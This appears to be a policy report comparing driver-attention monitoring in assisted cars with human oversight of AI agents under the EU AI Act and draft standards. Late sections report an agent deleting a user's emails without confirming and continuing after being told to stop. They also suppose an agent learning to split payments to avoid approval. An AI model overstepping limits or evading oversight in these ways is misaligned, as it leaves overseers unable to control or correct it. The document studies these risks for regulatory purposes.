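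Most of the evidence suggests that drivers pay less attention when the car assists them. In one simulator study, drivers got worse at telling safely stopped vehicles from hazardously stopped ones as the drive went on, and more so with assistance than without. In another, assisted drivers looked longer at billboards and recognised more of them afterwards. Strayer's drivers, who were talking on the phone, had recognised fewer. The two results are compatible, since a phone call takes attention away from what the driver sees, while a driver with little to do looks around for something more interesting.

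Some findings are more reassuring. Tesla owners in a US study kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time they used Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. That average doesn't show whether they looked away for half a second at a time or for six seconds. Several road studies, some of which measured brain activity, found drivers about as engaged with assistance as without it.

Experience may explain part of the disagreement. The road studies that found no loss of engagement tested drivers who were new to the technology and may have stayed alert because it was unfamiliar. A study of everyday driving found that experienced users were almost twice as likely to do something else at the wheel when the system was on. If reliance takes weeks to develop, a one-hour trial with beginners will make supervision look better than it is. The same would apply to a test of people who oversee AI agents.

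*Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), an earlier review for the same department, concluded that assistance makes drivers less attentive and that hands-off driving makes this worse. It had few direct comparisons to draw on. In one, a US survey, 38% of people using Nissan's ProPilot Assist, which shares the steering with the driver, had never received an inattention warning, compared with 10% of people using General Motors' hands-off Super Cruise. But Super Cruise may warn more readily, and the two systems may attract different buyers. Carsten and colleagues also doubted that the American findings fully apply to the UK, where they think drivers are less inclined to do other things at the wheel.

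### What the monitoring misses

Steering-wheel sensors can fail to detect that a driver has let go, and they can also trigger alerts when the driver is holding the wheel. According to Carsten and colleagues, most hands-on systems require only an occasional nudge of the wheel, and some American versions have let drivers keep their hands off for up to 70 seconds. Quartz reported that in a US study of Tesla drivers, about half of the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

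Cameras avoid that problem but have others. Drivers can buy "privacy" glasses that defeat eye tracking. Cameras also don't detect a wandering mind. When people think hard about something else, they look more at the road straight ahead and check the edges of the scene less. A system that rewards looking straight ahead may therefore rate a distracted driver as attentive. Carmakers told the European Commission's working group that current monitoring could not detect these signs of a wandering mind.

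Two fatal crashes in 2024 show how camera-based driver monitoring can fail even with ordinary visual distraction. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes but can't write rules, describes both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

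In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 120 km/h at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. Ford's system warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but it restarted the count whenever it detected a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. The table shows the Ford driver's last five seconds before impact. The final column applies the two-second buffer described earlier, assuming it was full at the start.

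| Where the driver looked | Duration | Ford's timer at the end (warns at 5 s) | Two-second buffer at the end (warns when empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 1.0 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | Empty after 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Empty after 0.4 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 s | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, and Ford's system rated him as attentive the whole time, with medium to high confidence. The buffer would have produced a warning 2.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 73 metres from the Honda. That would have been too late to stop, but it might have left time to swerve or slow down.

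Euro NCAP's rule, which calls for a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within 30, would probably have done better. NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Only four of those seconds fell within the final five, so he had looked away for at least ten seconds before the final five began. A warning would therefore have been due at least five seconds, or about 167 metres, before impact, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds between glances away, which restarts the count.

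Ford's figures, five seconds and 0.2 seconds, match the limits in Regulation 171. Under that regulation, the outcome in a case like this would depend on how the manufacturer chose to handle repeated short glances.

Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both of their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, and NTSB concluded that she had probably been using her phone. The monitoring system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, and a picture from its camera showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

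Investigators put another driver in the same position in a car of the same model and asked him to hold a phone there and look at it. The system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

The NTSB still considers Ford's combination of camera and wheel sensor better than a wheel sensor alone. It asked Ford to count accumulated short glances and to distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and it asked the federal road-safety agency to require both in new cars. The two crashes show what such a system can miss, but not how often, because investigators only see journeys that ended in a crash.

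### Whether warnings bring attention back

The driver in San Antonio had received two warnings to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. After the second warning, he kept looking mostly at the screen.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by insurers, and MIT's AgeLab studied how drivers respond to such warnings over time. In the study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, fourteen people who had never used a system of this kind drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. According to Roy's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), the drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. On average they responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging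 the wheel.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% while first reminders rose by 26%, so drivers had learned to respond sooner but needed reminding more often. Quartz reports that they also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert ended. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the system had taught people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

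In the Tesla study, only 16 of the 3,858 warnings escalated far enough to lock the driver out. A regulator who looked only at escalations would have concluded that supervision was improving. The fleet reports under Regulation 171 have the same weakness, because they count automatic stops but not warnings. An overseer who has to click a button every few minutes to show that he is watching an AI agent could likewise learn to click without watching.

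In a companion study, 29 volunteers drove Volvos with Pilot Assist, which also requires hands on the wheel. They were distracted for about 30% of the time they used it. Three groups of volunteers had different versions of the software, and the researchers could not tell whether this explained the differences between the groups. But they linked the system to more distraction in all three groups.

Both studies were small and involved hands-on systems, so they provide little evidence on how people adapt to a camera that tracks their eyes. Nudging the steering wheel doesn't satisfy such a camera, but the San Antonio driver satisfied one with glances of less than half a second.

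Average response times can also hide the most dangerous cases. Carsten and colleagues describe a test-track study in which drivers using Autopilot hands-free had to take back control. Doing another task did not change their average response time, but it lengthened the slow responses, those around the 85th percentile. In three cases, the driver never responded. Someone who sets a time limit for overseers should therefore specify what share of them must meet it.

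### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS also rates how well systems guard against inattention and misuse. A "good" rating requires monitoring of both gaze and hands, several kinds of escalating alert, and driver involvement in automatic lane changes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). None of the first 14 systems IIHS rated earned a "good" rating.

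| Rating, March 2024 | Number of systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | None |
| Acceptable | 1 | Lexus Teammate |
| Marginal | 2 | GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-Link |
| Poor | 11 | Ford BlueCruise, Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta) |

IIHS wants the driver to take part in lane changes, while the latest amendments to UNECE Regulation 171 let the car change lanes without the driver's confirmation.

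IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates each system's design, so a better grade does not prove that a system has fewer crashes. NTSB notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports, which also rates these systems, reached different verdicts on some of the same vehicles. Experts apparently agree that safeguards matter but disagree about which ones matter most.

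### Whether crashes fall

Nobody has shown that driver monitoring reduces crashes in assisted cars. The review for the Department for Transport called for comparisons of crashes and near misses between people who use assistance systems and people who don't. In the press release for the safeguard ratings, Harkey said of partial automation that "there is little evidence it makes driving safer" (quoted in Jotup's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*).

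Comparing crash rates fairly would be difficult because people use these systems mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than other roads. A low crash rate with assistance may therefore be due to the road. To isolate the effect of monitoring, a researcher would need to compare cars with the same assistance but different monitoring, driven on similar roads by similar people. Serious crashes are rare, so the study would also need to cover a very large number of kilometres.

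Basic crash data in the United States are also incomplete. Carmakers must report certain crashes that happen while a Level 2 system is on, but they can report only the ones they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum that Ford's staff monitor. The car's BlueCruise module had recorded nothing about the crash. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably does not show the full extent of such crashes. A manufacturer may therefore have few reports because its cars are safe or because it does not learn about many of their crashes.

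The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, commissioned a broader assessment of driver assistance in Europe, MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2025). Its survey, with almost 13,500 responses, found that drivers trust adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, much more than lane keeping. About 31% said they switched lane keeping off. Its literature review also found that several assistance technologies could prevent a substantial number of crashes, but these include emergency braking, which acts only for a moment and doesn't require the driver to supervise it. The survey is evidence that people switch off systems they dislike, but it doesn't measure whether people who leave them on are paying attention.

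### The Tesla recall

The United States has also tried to improve monitoring in cars that were already on the road. From 2021, NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, investigated Tesla's Autopilot. According to F&I and Showroom, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. The investigation combined crash analysis, vehicle evaluations and research on driver behaviour (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

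After discussions with the agency, Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 for about two million cars, covering every model with Autopilot. Tesla accepted that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with stronger controls on driver engagement.

According to Carrier Management (2024), when NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla in April 2024, it found that a "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a system that let drivers do so much, and that this mismatch had created a "critical safety gap". At the same time, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

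NHTSA had several reasons to doubt the update. Drivers had crashed updated cars at least 20 times. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that the agency also tested cars before and after the update and found no difference in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was covered. With the camera covered, the car has to rely on the steering wheel, so the update had apparently not made the hands-on check any quicker. The test does not show how an updated car behaves with the camera uncovered.

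The 20 crashes are harder to interpret because they show only that the update did not prevent every crash. To know whether it helped, NHTSA would need crash counts and the distance driven with Autopilot for the periods before and after the update.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The completion rate counts updated cars, so a recall can be almost complete without anyone knowing whether drivers supervise better. The congressman's 2026 question about sleeping Tesla drivers was much the same as the one NHTSA had opened its inquiry to answer.

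### A monitor for the monitor

ETSC thinks Level 2 assistance is flawed in its basic design, which is a deeper problem than weak monitoring. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) made this argument in September 2024, before UNECE had decided on hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres.

He starts from the premise that regulators accept a Level 2 system that can't handle every situation because the driver is there to handle the rest. Drivers therefore need to know which situations the system can't handle, and many don't. The Department for Transport cites a survey of more than 700 people in which only 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night.

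Mütze argues that drivers rely more on a better system. He discusses a study that found Autopilot users did not trust the system too much, apparently because it failed often enough to keep them alert. If that is right, safe supervision depends on regular failures, which no regulator could require of a car in traffic. As the system improves, drivers have less reason to watch it, although the remaining failures can still kill them.

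People are also poor at watching a machine for long periods, as the aviation industry has long known, so regulators add a camera to monitor the driver. But Mütze argues that even a perfect camera would not solve the problem. He cites research in which drivers saw a hazard developing and still didn't intervene, because they expected the car to deal with it, an expectation that measuring their gaze would not reveal.

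He puts part of this under the heading "Ironies of Automation", the title of a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and take over in a crisis with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge anticipated the second monitor too, asking who notices when the alarm meant to alert the operator stops working properly.

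The evidence supports most of Mütze's steps, some more strongly than others. In many studies, trust grew with use. But in one road study, drivers came to trust the system less in difficult situations, such as a deer crossing the road, so experience can also teach people the system's limits. The evidence that people monitor badly is stronger from simulators than from real traffic, where a mistake can hurt them.

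The weakest step in Mütze's argument is from imperfect supervision to greater danger. Assisted driving could make drivers less attentive and still lead to fewer crashes, because people who steer by hand also look at their phones, and their cars are less able to compensate. Mütze does not claim to have ruled this out. He appeals to the precautionary principle and wants regulators to prohibit these extra functions until scientists agree that they are safe. In the meantime, he would put the effort into Level 3 systems, which don't need constant supervision and don't leave an untrained driver responsible for what the car decides to do.

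UNECE concedes some of this in its introduction to Regulation 171. It responds with further safeguards, from escalating warnings to automatic stops and lockouts. None of these would have helped in San Antonio unless the system had first recognised that the driver was distracted.

MdynamiX, an engineering firm that works closely with carmakers, argues that safety benefits depend on drivers accepting and using the technology. It also suggests that hands-off Level 2 driving could help bring about Level 3, because everyone involved would gain experience. But the firm acknowledges that it could instead hold Level 3 back, since manufacturers might settle for cheaper sensors that are not good enough for Level 3.

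In a Swedish motorway study that the Department for Transport describes, driver assistance had little or no effect on fatigue by day and made drivers sleepier at night. These results don't support another common argument, that assistance makes driving less tiring.

Mütze's paradox may be avoidable for AI agents. Testers can't safely fake a failure in a car at 130 km/h, but software can show an overseer a harmful action that it will never carry out. Such a seeded fault would give the overseer a reason to stay alert even if the agent rarely failed, and it would show whether the overseer was paying attention.

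### China and Norway ask for the evidence

In January 2026, China asked a UN working party for outcome data of this kind as evidence that earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe. China was developing its own national standard, and its representative asked whether anyone had carried out evaluations or surveys, or collected feedback on safety. Norway's representative raised a similar question, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

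The drafting chair replied that the amendments only added new uses. That makes the question more pressing, because a regulator extending a system to new roads and manoeuvres needs to know how well it worked on the old ones. The working party's chair said that the regulation, like any other, was expected to improve safety. The working party then adopted the draft without the evidence and sent it on for the June vote.

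The task force's documents, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, do include a summary of tests of Level 2 vehicles by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. But vehicle tests can't replace data on what drivers do over months of ordinary use. Regulation 171 had been in force for only 16 months, and manufacturers have to report on their fleets once a year, so its reporting system had hardly had time to produce an answer.

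## What AI law and draft standards require of human oversight

Vehicle regulators have set measurable limits but have little evidence that they keep drivers attentive. The AI Act sets no such limits for human oversight. Article 14 makes the provider of a system responsible for oversight duties, and Article 26 does the same for the deployer. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

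### Article 14 clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

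An inspector could check whether a provider has any such measures, but could not tell from these paragraphs whether the measures are enough. Paragraphs 4 and 5 are more specific.

| Clause | What it requires | Can an inspector test it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Overseers can "properly understand" the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | No, because it sets no level of understanding |
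| 4(b) | Overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | No |
| 4(c) | Overseers can correctly interpret the output | Partly, by comparing their reading with a known answer, but there is no pass mark |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Mostly, by trying each function |
| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Mostly, but there is no time limit and no definition of a safe state |
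| 5 | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Yes, where the duty applies |

The stop function looks like the easiest of these to test. Suppose a recruitment agent is sending rejections to 200 applicants when the recruiter notices that it has misread the job requirements. She presses stop after 60 emails. An inspector can repeat this at random moments, count how many more emails go out, and check whether the applicant database still matches what people have been told. But the inspector would have to decide how many extra emails are acceptable, because Article 14 sets no limit. The recruiter also can't unsend the first 60 emails and can only send corrections. The overseer's powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate", so the provider could argue that a correction is good enough.

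Clause 4(a) is harder to test because the provider only has to enable overseers to understand the system. A provider could claim to have done so by supplying a long manual and a training video. Article 14 has no equivalent of the driver monitoring in Regulation 171, so an AI system does not have to detect that its overseer has left the room.

The duty on automation bias requires overseers to "remain aware" of it, but an overseer who can explain the bias well may still approve the next wrong answer, just as drivers who know that texting is dangerous still text. Seeding faults in the overseer's normal work would be far more useful than a quiz on awareness because it would test over-reliance itself, but an authority could not easily demand it on the basis of that wording.

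The two-person rule for biometric matches is the closest in the article to a vehicle requirement. An inspector can try to proceed with one confirmation, or with two from the same account, and see whether the system allows it. The rule's word "separately" is important because a second reviewer catches more errors when judging independently. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, and they judge independently, both will confirm about one false match in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and copies it, the rate goes back to one in five. An inspector therefore also needs to check what the second reviewer can see.

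EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This is a large exception, and it covers areas where a false match can do a person serious harm.

### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market-surveillance authority. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

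The only numerical requirement that applies to deployers in general is to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. An inspector can check this easily. The logs may also show that oversight failed, but no one is required to look for this. For example, a recruiter who approved 400 rejections in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each, but Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to calculate that average from the log.

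The article doesn't specify hours of training or limit workload. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the general duty to train staff in AI. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee "any specific level" of it for any individual. The stricter duty on overseers' competence in Article 26 is unchanged, so someone must still decide what competence is "necessary".

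Vehicle regulators never had to deal with workload, because a car has one driver. A provider might test its recruitment agent with a reviewer who handles 50 applications a day. The deployer might then give its reviewer 600, which leaves 45 seconds for each in a working day of seven and a half hours. Under Article 26, deployers are free to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, but they must follow the instructions for use. A provider could therefore write a maximum workload into those instructions, which would give an inspector a limit to enforce without a change in the law.

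### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them a few days beforehand. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the 2028 date is a year later than planned.

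In the recitals, the European Union's main reasons for the delay are that the technical standards and other guidance were late, and that the national authorities were too. Companies would have had to demonstrate "effective" oversight with nothing to measure it against. Lawmakers gave the standards bodies more time and left Article 14 unchanged, rather than writing some of the missing detail into the Act.

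Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company starts selling a recruitment agent in November 2027 and leaves its design alone, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 will apply to it. High-risk systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Few agents are likely to stay unchanged for long, since their providers often replace the underlying model. But someone will have to judge which changes count as significant, as with software updates for cars.

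### How a standard creates a presumption

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. These are technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. For AI, CEN and CENELEC do this through a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission sends observers and reviews each finished text. If the text reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

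That reference creates a legal presumption that a system complying with the standard also complies with the corresponding requirements of the Act. An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers those requirements, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. A standard that covered only the stop button would give no presumption about automation bias.

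The content of the standard matters even more because most providers will assess their own systems. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, notes that the Act requires external control only in very limited cases. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may currently need assessment by an outside body. No body comparable to RDW, with its thousand test runs, will examine a recruitment agent before it goes on sale.

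Suppose the standard told providers to test for automation bias but set no threshold. A provider could comply by testing 12 overseers, finding that they catch 30% of the system's errors, and filing the result. An authority would then have to prove that 30% is not effective oversight. A threshold would remove that burden, but one as low as the 40% in the EU's drowsiness rule would legally protect weak oversight.

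### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. Older documents refer instead to Part 1 of the series, which originally covered oversight, logging and transparency. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 1 simply as "Logging".

Germany's standards body, DIN, published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Following the standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity only after it had been published and the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission has tried to shorten this last stage. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission would check every draft's eligibility before the public enquiry. Its representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage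 of technical expertise.

The contents list DIN published shows that the drafters have taken up several problems Article 14 leaves open. The last column below lists what an inspector would need from each clause.

| Clause title | Nearest vehicle rule | What would make it testable |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Five-second limit on looking away | A time limit, or a fixed method for calculating one |
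| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | None, since a driver must be able to intervene at any time | A condition for using the clause, and a required substitute for the overseer |
| Overload and conflict | None, since a car has one driver | A maximum number of alerts or decisions per overseer |
| Testing for automation bias | None, since approval tests examine the car and not its future drivers | A number of seeded faults and a minimum detection rate |
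| Safe state transition | Automatic stop | A time limit and a list of what must be true after the stop |

The clause on reaction timeframe is in a group on risk management, directly after one on identifying risk scenarios. This suggests that providers will work out the time from the hazard, as in the reaction time budget. UNECE could settle on five seconds because all cars use roads at broadly similar speeds. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's entry for the draft, describes it as not specific to any sector, and no single figure would suit both an insulin pump and a loan application. A general standard can still prescribe how to derive the figure, and require the provider to publish it and test against it.

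The clause on infeasible real-time intervention could be the most important one for agents. If an agent completes a harmful action in one second and a person needs ten to judge it, the person can't stop it in time, however attentive they are. The provider could make the agent wait before risky actions or prevent it from taking them. It could also let the agent act and have somebody review the results later, which is cheaper but only works if the harm is reversible. A strict clause would require providers to try delays and restrictions before relying on later review, while a loose one would let them declare intervention infeasible just because they had built a fast agent.

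The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring resembles what a Level 2 driver does, while alert-triggered intervention is closer to the role of a Level 3 driver. Retrospective review has no equivalent in driving. Approving each action in advance is probably the most familiar way to supervise an agent. The draft does not list it as a separate category, though the drafters may have included it in one of the three.

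The page numbers also show that the clause on automation bias, including the part on testing, takes up less than a page. The requirements for biometric systems take up about three pages and include a clause on keeping the reviewers independent of each other. The European Commission took considerably more than a page to describe its test for distraction warnings. A short clause could still contain a number and a pass rule, but probably not instructions for choosing the faults, recruiting the overseers and counting the results.

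### Spain's guide and its forced errors

A guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) describes a test for automation bias in more detail. The guide is based on the country's pilot scheme for AI regulation. It is not legally binding, and the agency plans to update it as the standards develop.

AESIA recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses this mode before release, and in training, to check whether its staff trust the system too much. In the guide's example, a system that manages insulin doses proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the correct dose.

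This is a seeded-fault test, and a regulator could adopt it with few changes. But AESIA does not specify how many errors to plant, how hard they should be to find, or what share the doctor must catch. It also restricts the mode to test environments, because a planted error could cause a real one during actual use. That is a sensible precaution for insulin, but doctors who know they are in a test will probably look more carefully than they would in daily work. The case for keeping such tests out of daily work is weaker where software can reliably block a planted action before it takes effect.

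The guide also lists the documents that providers and deployers can draw up as evidence of compliance. For forced errors, the list includes manuals that describe the function, but not the results. A provider could therefore have complete documents even if every doctor in the trial accepted the wrong dose.

For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It discourages review after the fact because the harm may be hard to reverse. Yet it concedes that validating every action is often impossible at high volumes. The guide gives no limit on how many decisions one person can validate properly, so a deployer could follow the advice and still give the reviewer only 45 seconds per application.

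One of AESIA's simpler recommendations is that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. An inspector could then calculate how often overseers change anything. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is reading its output. The planted errors would help to tell these apart.

### Standards outside the AI Act

An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, has also reached the draft stage. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of its public enquiry. The standard offers guidance, and such standards normally contain recommendations, which a provider can ignore without failing any requirement. Following this one would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

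It could still influence European rules, because the European Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit the law. Otherwise the Commission asks for new ones, as it did for quality management after finding that the goals and definitions of the existing ISO/IEC standard did not match the Act's.

The European draft may be used outside the EU. BSI has put it out for comment as a future British standard, although the AI Act is not law in the United Kingdom. A British company could use the standard as a benchmark for its own overseers, or a customer could write it into a contract. The Act itself can apply if the company sells its system in the EU or people there use the system's output.

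### Where AI agents fit

All of this helps with AI agents only if the oversight duties cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act does not define an agent, and argues that lawmakers left the definition out on purpose to avoid rewriting the law whenever the technology changed. An agent easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy", but whether Article 14 applies depends on what the agent is used for.

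| Agent | What it does | Does its work count as high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks applicants, drafts rejections | Yes |
| Customer service | Answers questions, changes orders, pays refunds | If it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Accounting | Checks invoices and triggers payments | If it evaluates creditworthiness |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Not on the basis of these tasks alone |

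The table follows the classification by Nannini and colleagues. Under it, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to make an accounting agent stoppable, even though the agent could pay a forged invoice for €500,000, but a tool that merely ranks job applicants for a human recruiter has to meet the whole article. This is because the Act concentrates on health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company can usually protect itself against financial loss by contract. But the classification depends very little on how much an agent does alone or whether anyone can undo its actions, which largely determine how hard the agent is to supervise.

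AI in regulated products can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component. The July 2026 amendments excluded from this category systems used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

The same amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that defines which technologies an assessment body may examine. The list gives it as an example of emerging technologies that fit no other code, and the European Union again provides no definition. The European Commission calls its own regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". It points out that autonomy and tool use can count towards classifying the underlying model as a systemic risk, which brings further duties for the company that makes the model. Those duties concern the model's risks in general and don't give the people using an agent, such as an accounts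 department, a way to stop it.

*AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines of 19 May 2026 on which systems are high-risk. These are not strictly binding, but regulators are likely to follow them. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which would be an obvious place for a worked example involving an AI agent.

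Even where Article 14 applies, agents raise problems that its drafters may not have anticipated. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could teach an agent to evade oversight. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to split a large payment into small ones that need no approval. A driver-assistance system may fail to detect that its driver is distracted, but it has no comparable incentive to distract her. Testing the stop button would not reveal such evasion, so an inspector would also have to check which actions reach the overseer.

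They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. A person trained on the agent's behaviour in January may be supervising rather different behaviour by June. The overseer would then need to be tested again, much as a vehicle authority may demand new tests after a software update.

In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintained its rules already gave regulators the tools they needed, but legal experts questioned how far those powers reach. The incident is weak evidence about Article 14 in particular, because that article concerns the oversight of high-risk systems in use and this model was still in a developer's test.

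Two of the Commission's advisory groups, on science and on ethics, then issued a joint statement on 16 November calling for stronger safeguards. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that they want stronger testing and oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The last two criteria would cover many agents that the present list leaves out, including one that makes irreversible payments. The advisers also ask for "meaningful human oversight", which an inspector would find as hard to measure as "effective" oversight.

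## How people supervise AI agents and which parts of it can be measured

The AI Act largely lets providers and deployers decide what an overseer does. Companies that make AI agents have already had to decide this in their products, and they and academic researchers have begun to publish data on how users behave. Much of this data concerns programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own users, reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions its customers' agents take.

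### Four ways to supervise one task

Suppose an AI agent is rebooking a traveller's cancelled flight, moving her hotel booking and writing to her client. If the agent misreads a date and chooses a flight that leaves a day late, her options depend on how she supervises it.

| Arrangement | What she sees | What she can still prevent or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A request before every step, including each search | Everything, because the agent waits for her each time |
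| Approving only risky actions | Requests to pay, change the hotel booking and send the email | Those three steps, but the agent has already read her mail and searched the web |
| Watching and interrupting | A running list of steps | Whatever the agent has not done yet, though the payment may go through before she has read that line |
| Reviewing afterwards | The new itinerary and a log | Only what the airline and the hotel agree to reverse; she can correct the email but not unsend it |

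The second arrangement requires somebody to decide which actions are risky. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company does this for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write files and whether it can reach the internet, and it needs approval to go beyond those limits. The user can approve a single action or all actions of that type for the session.

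This removes most requests, but a busy agent still produces many. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in an afternoon stops 72 times. OpenAI now lets a second AI model answer these requests, which left three of the 720 for a person.

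Interrupting an agent works only if the agent stops. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), an analysis of 30 incidents with coding agents, reports that even experienced developers sometimes could not tell whether the software enforced a limit or the model had only been told to respect it. An inspector could find out by ordering the agent to exceed the limit and seeing whether the software blocks it.

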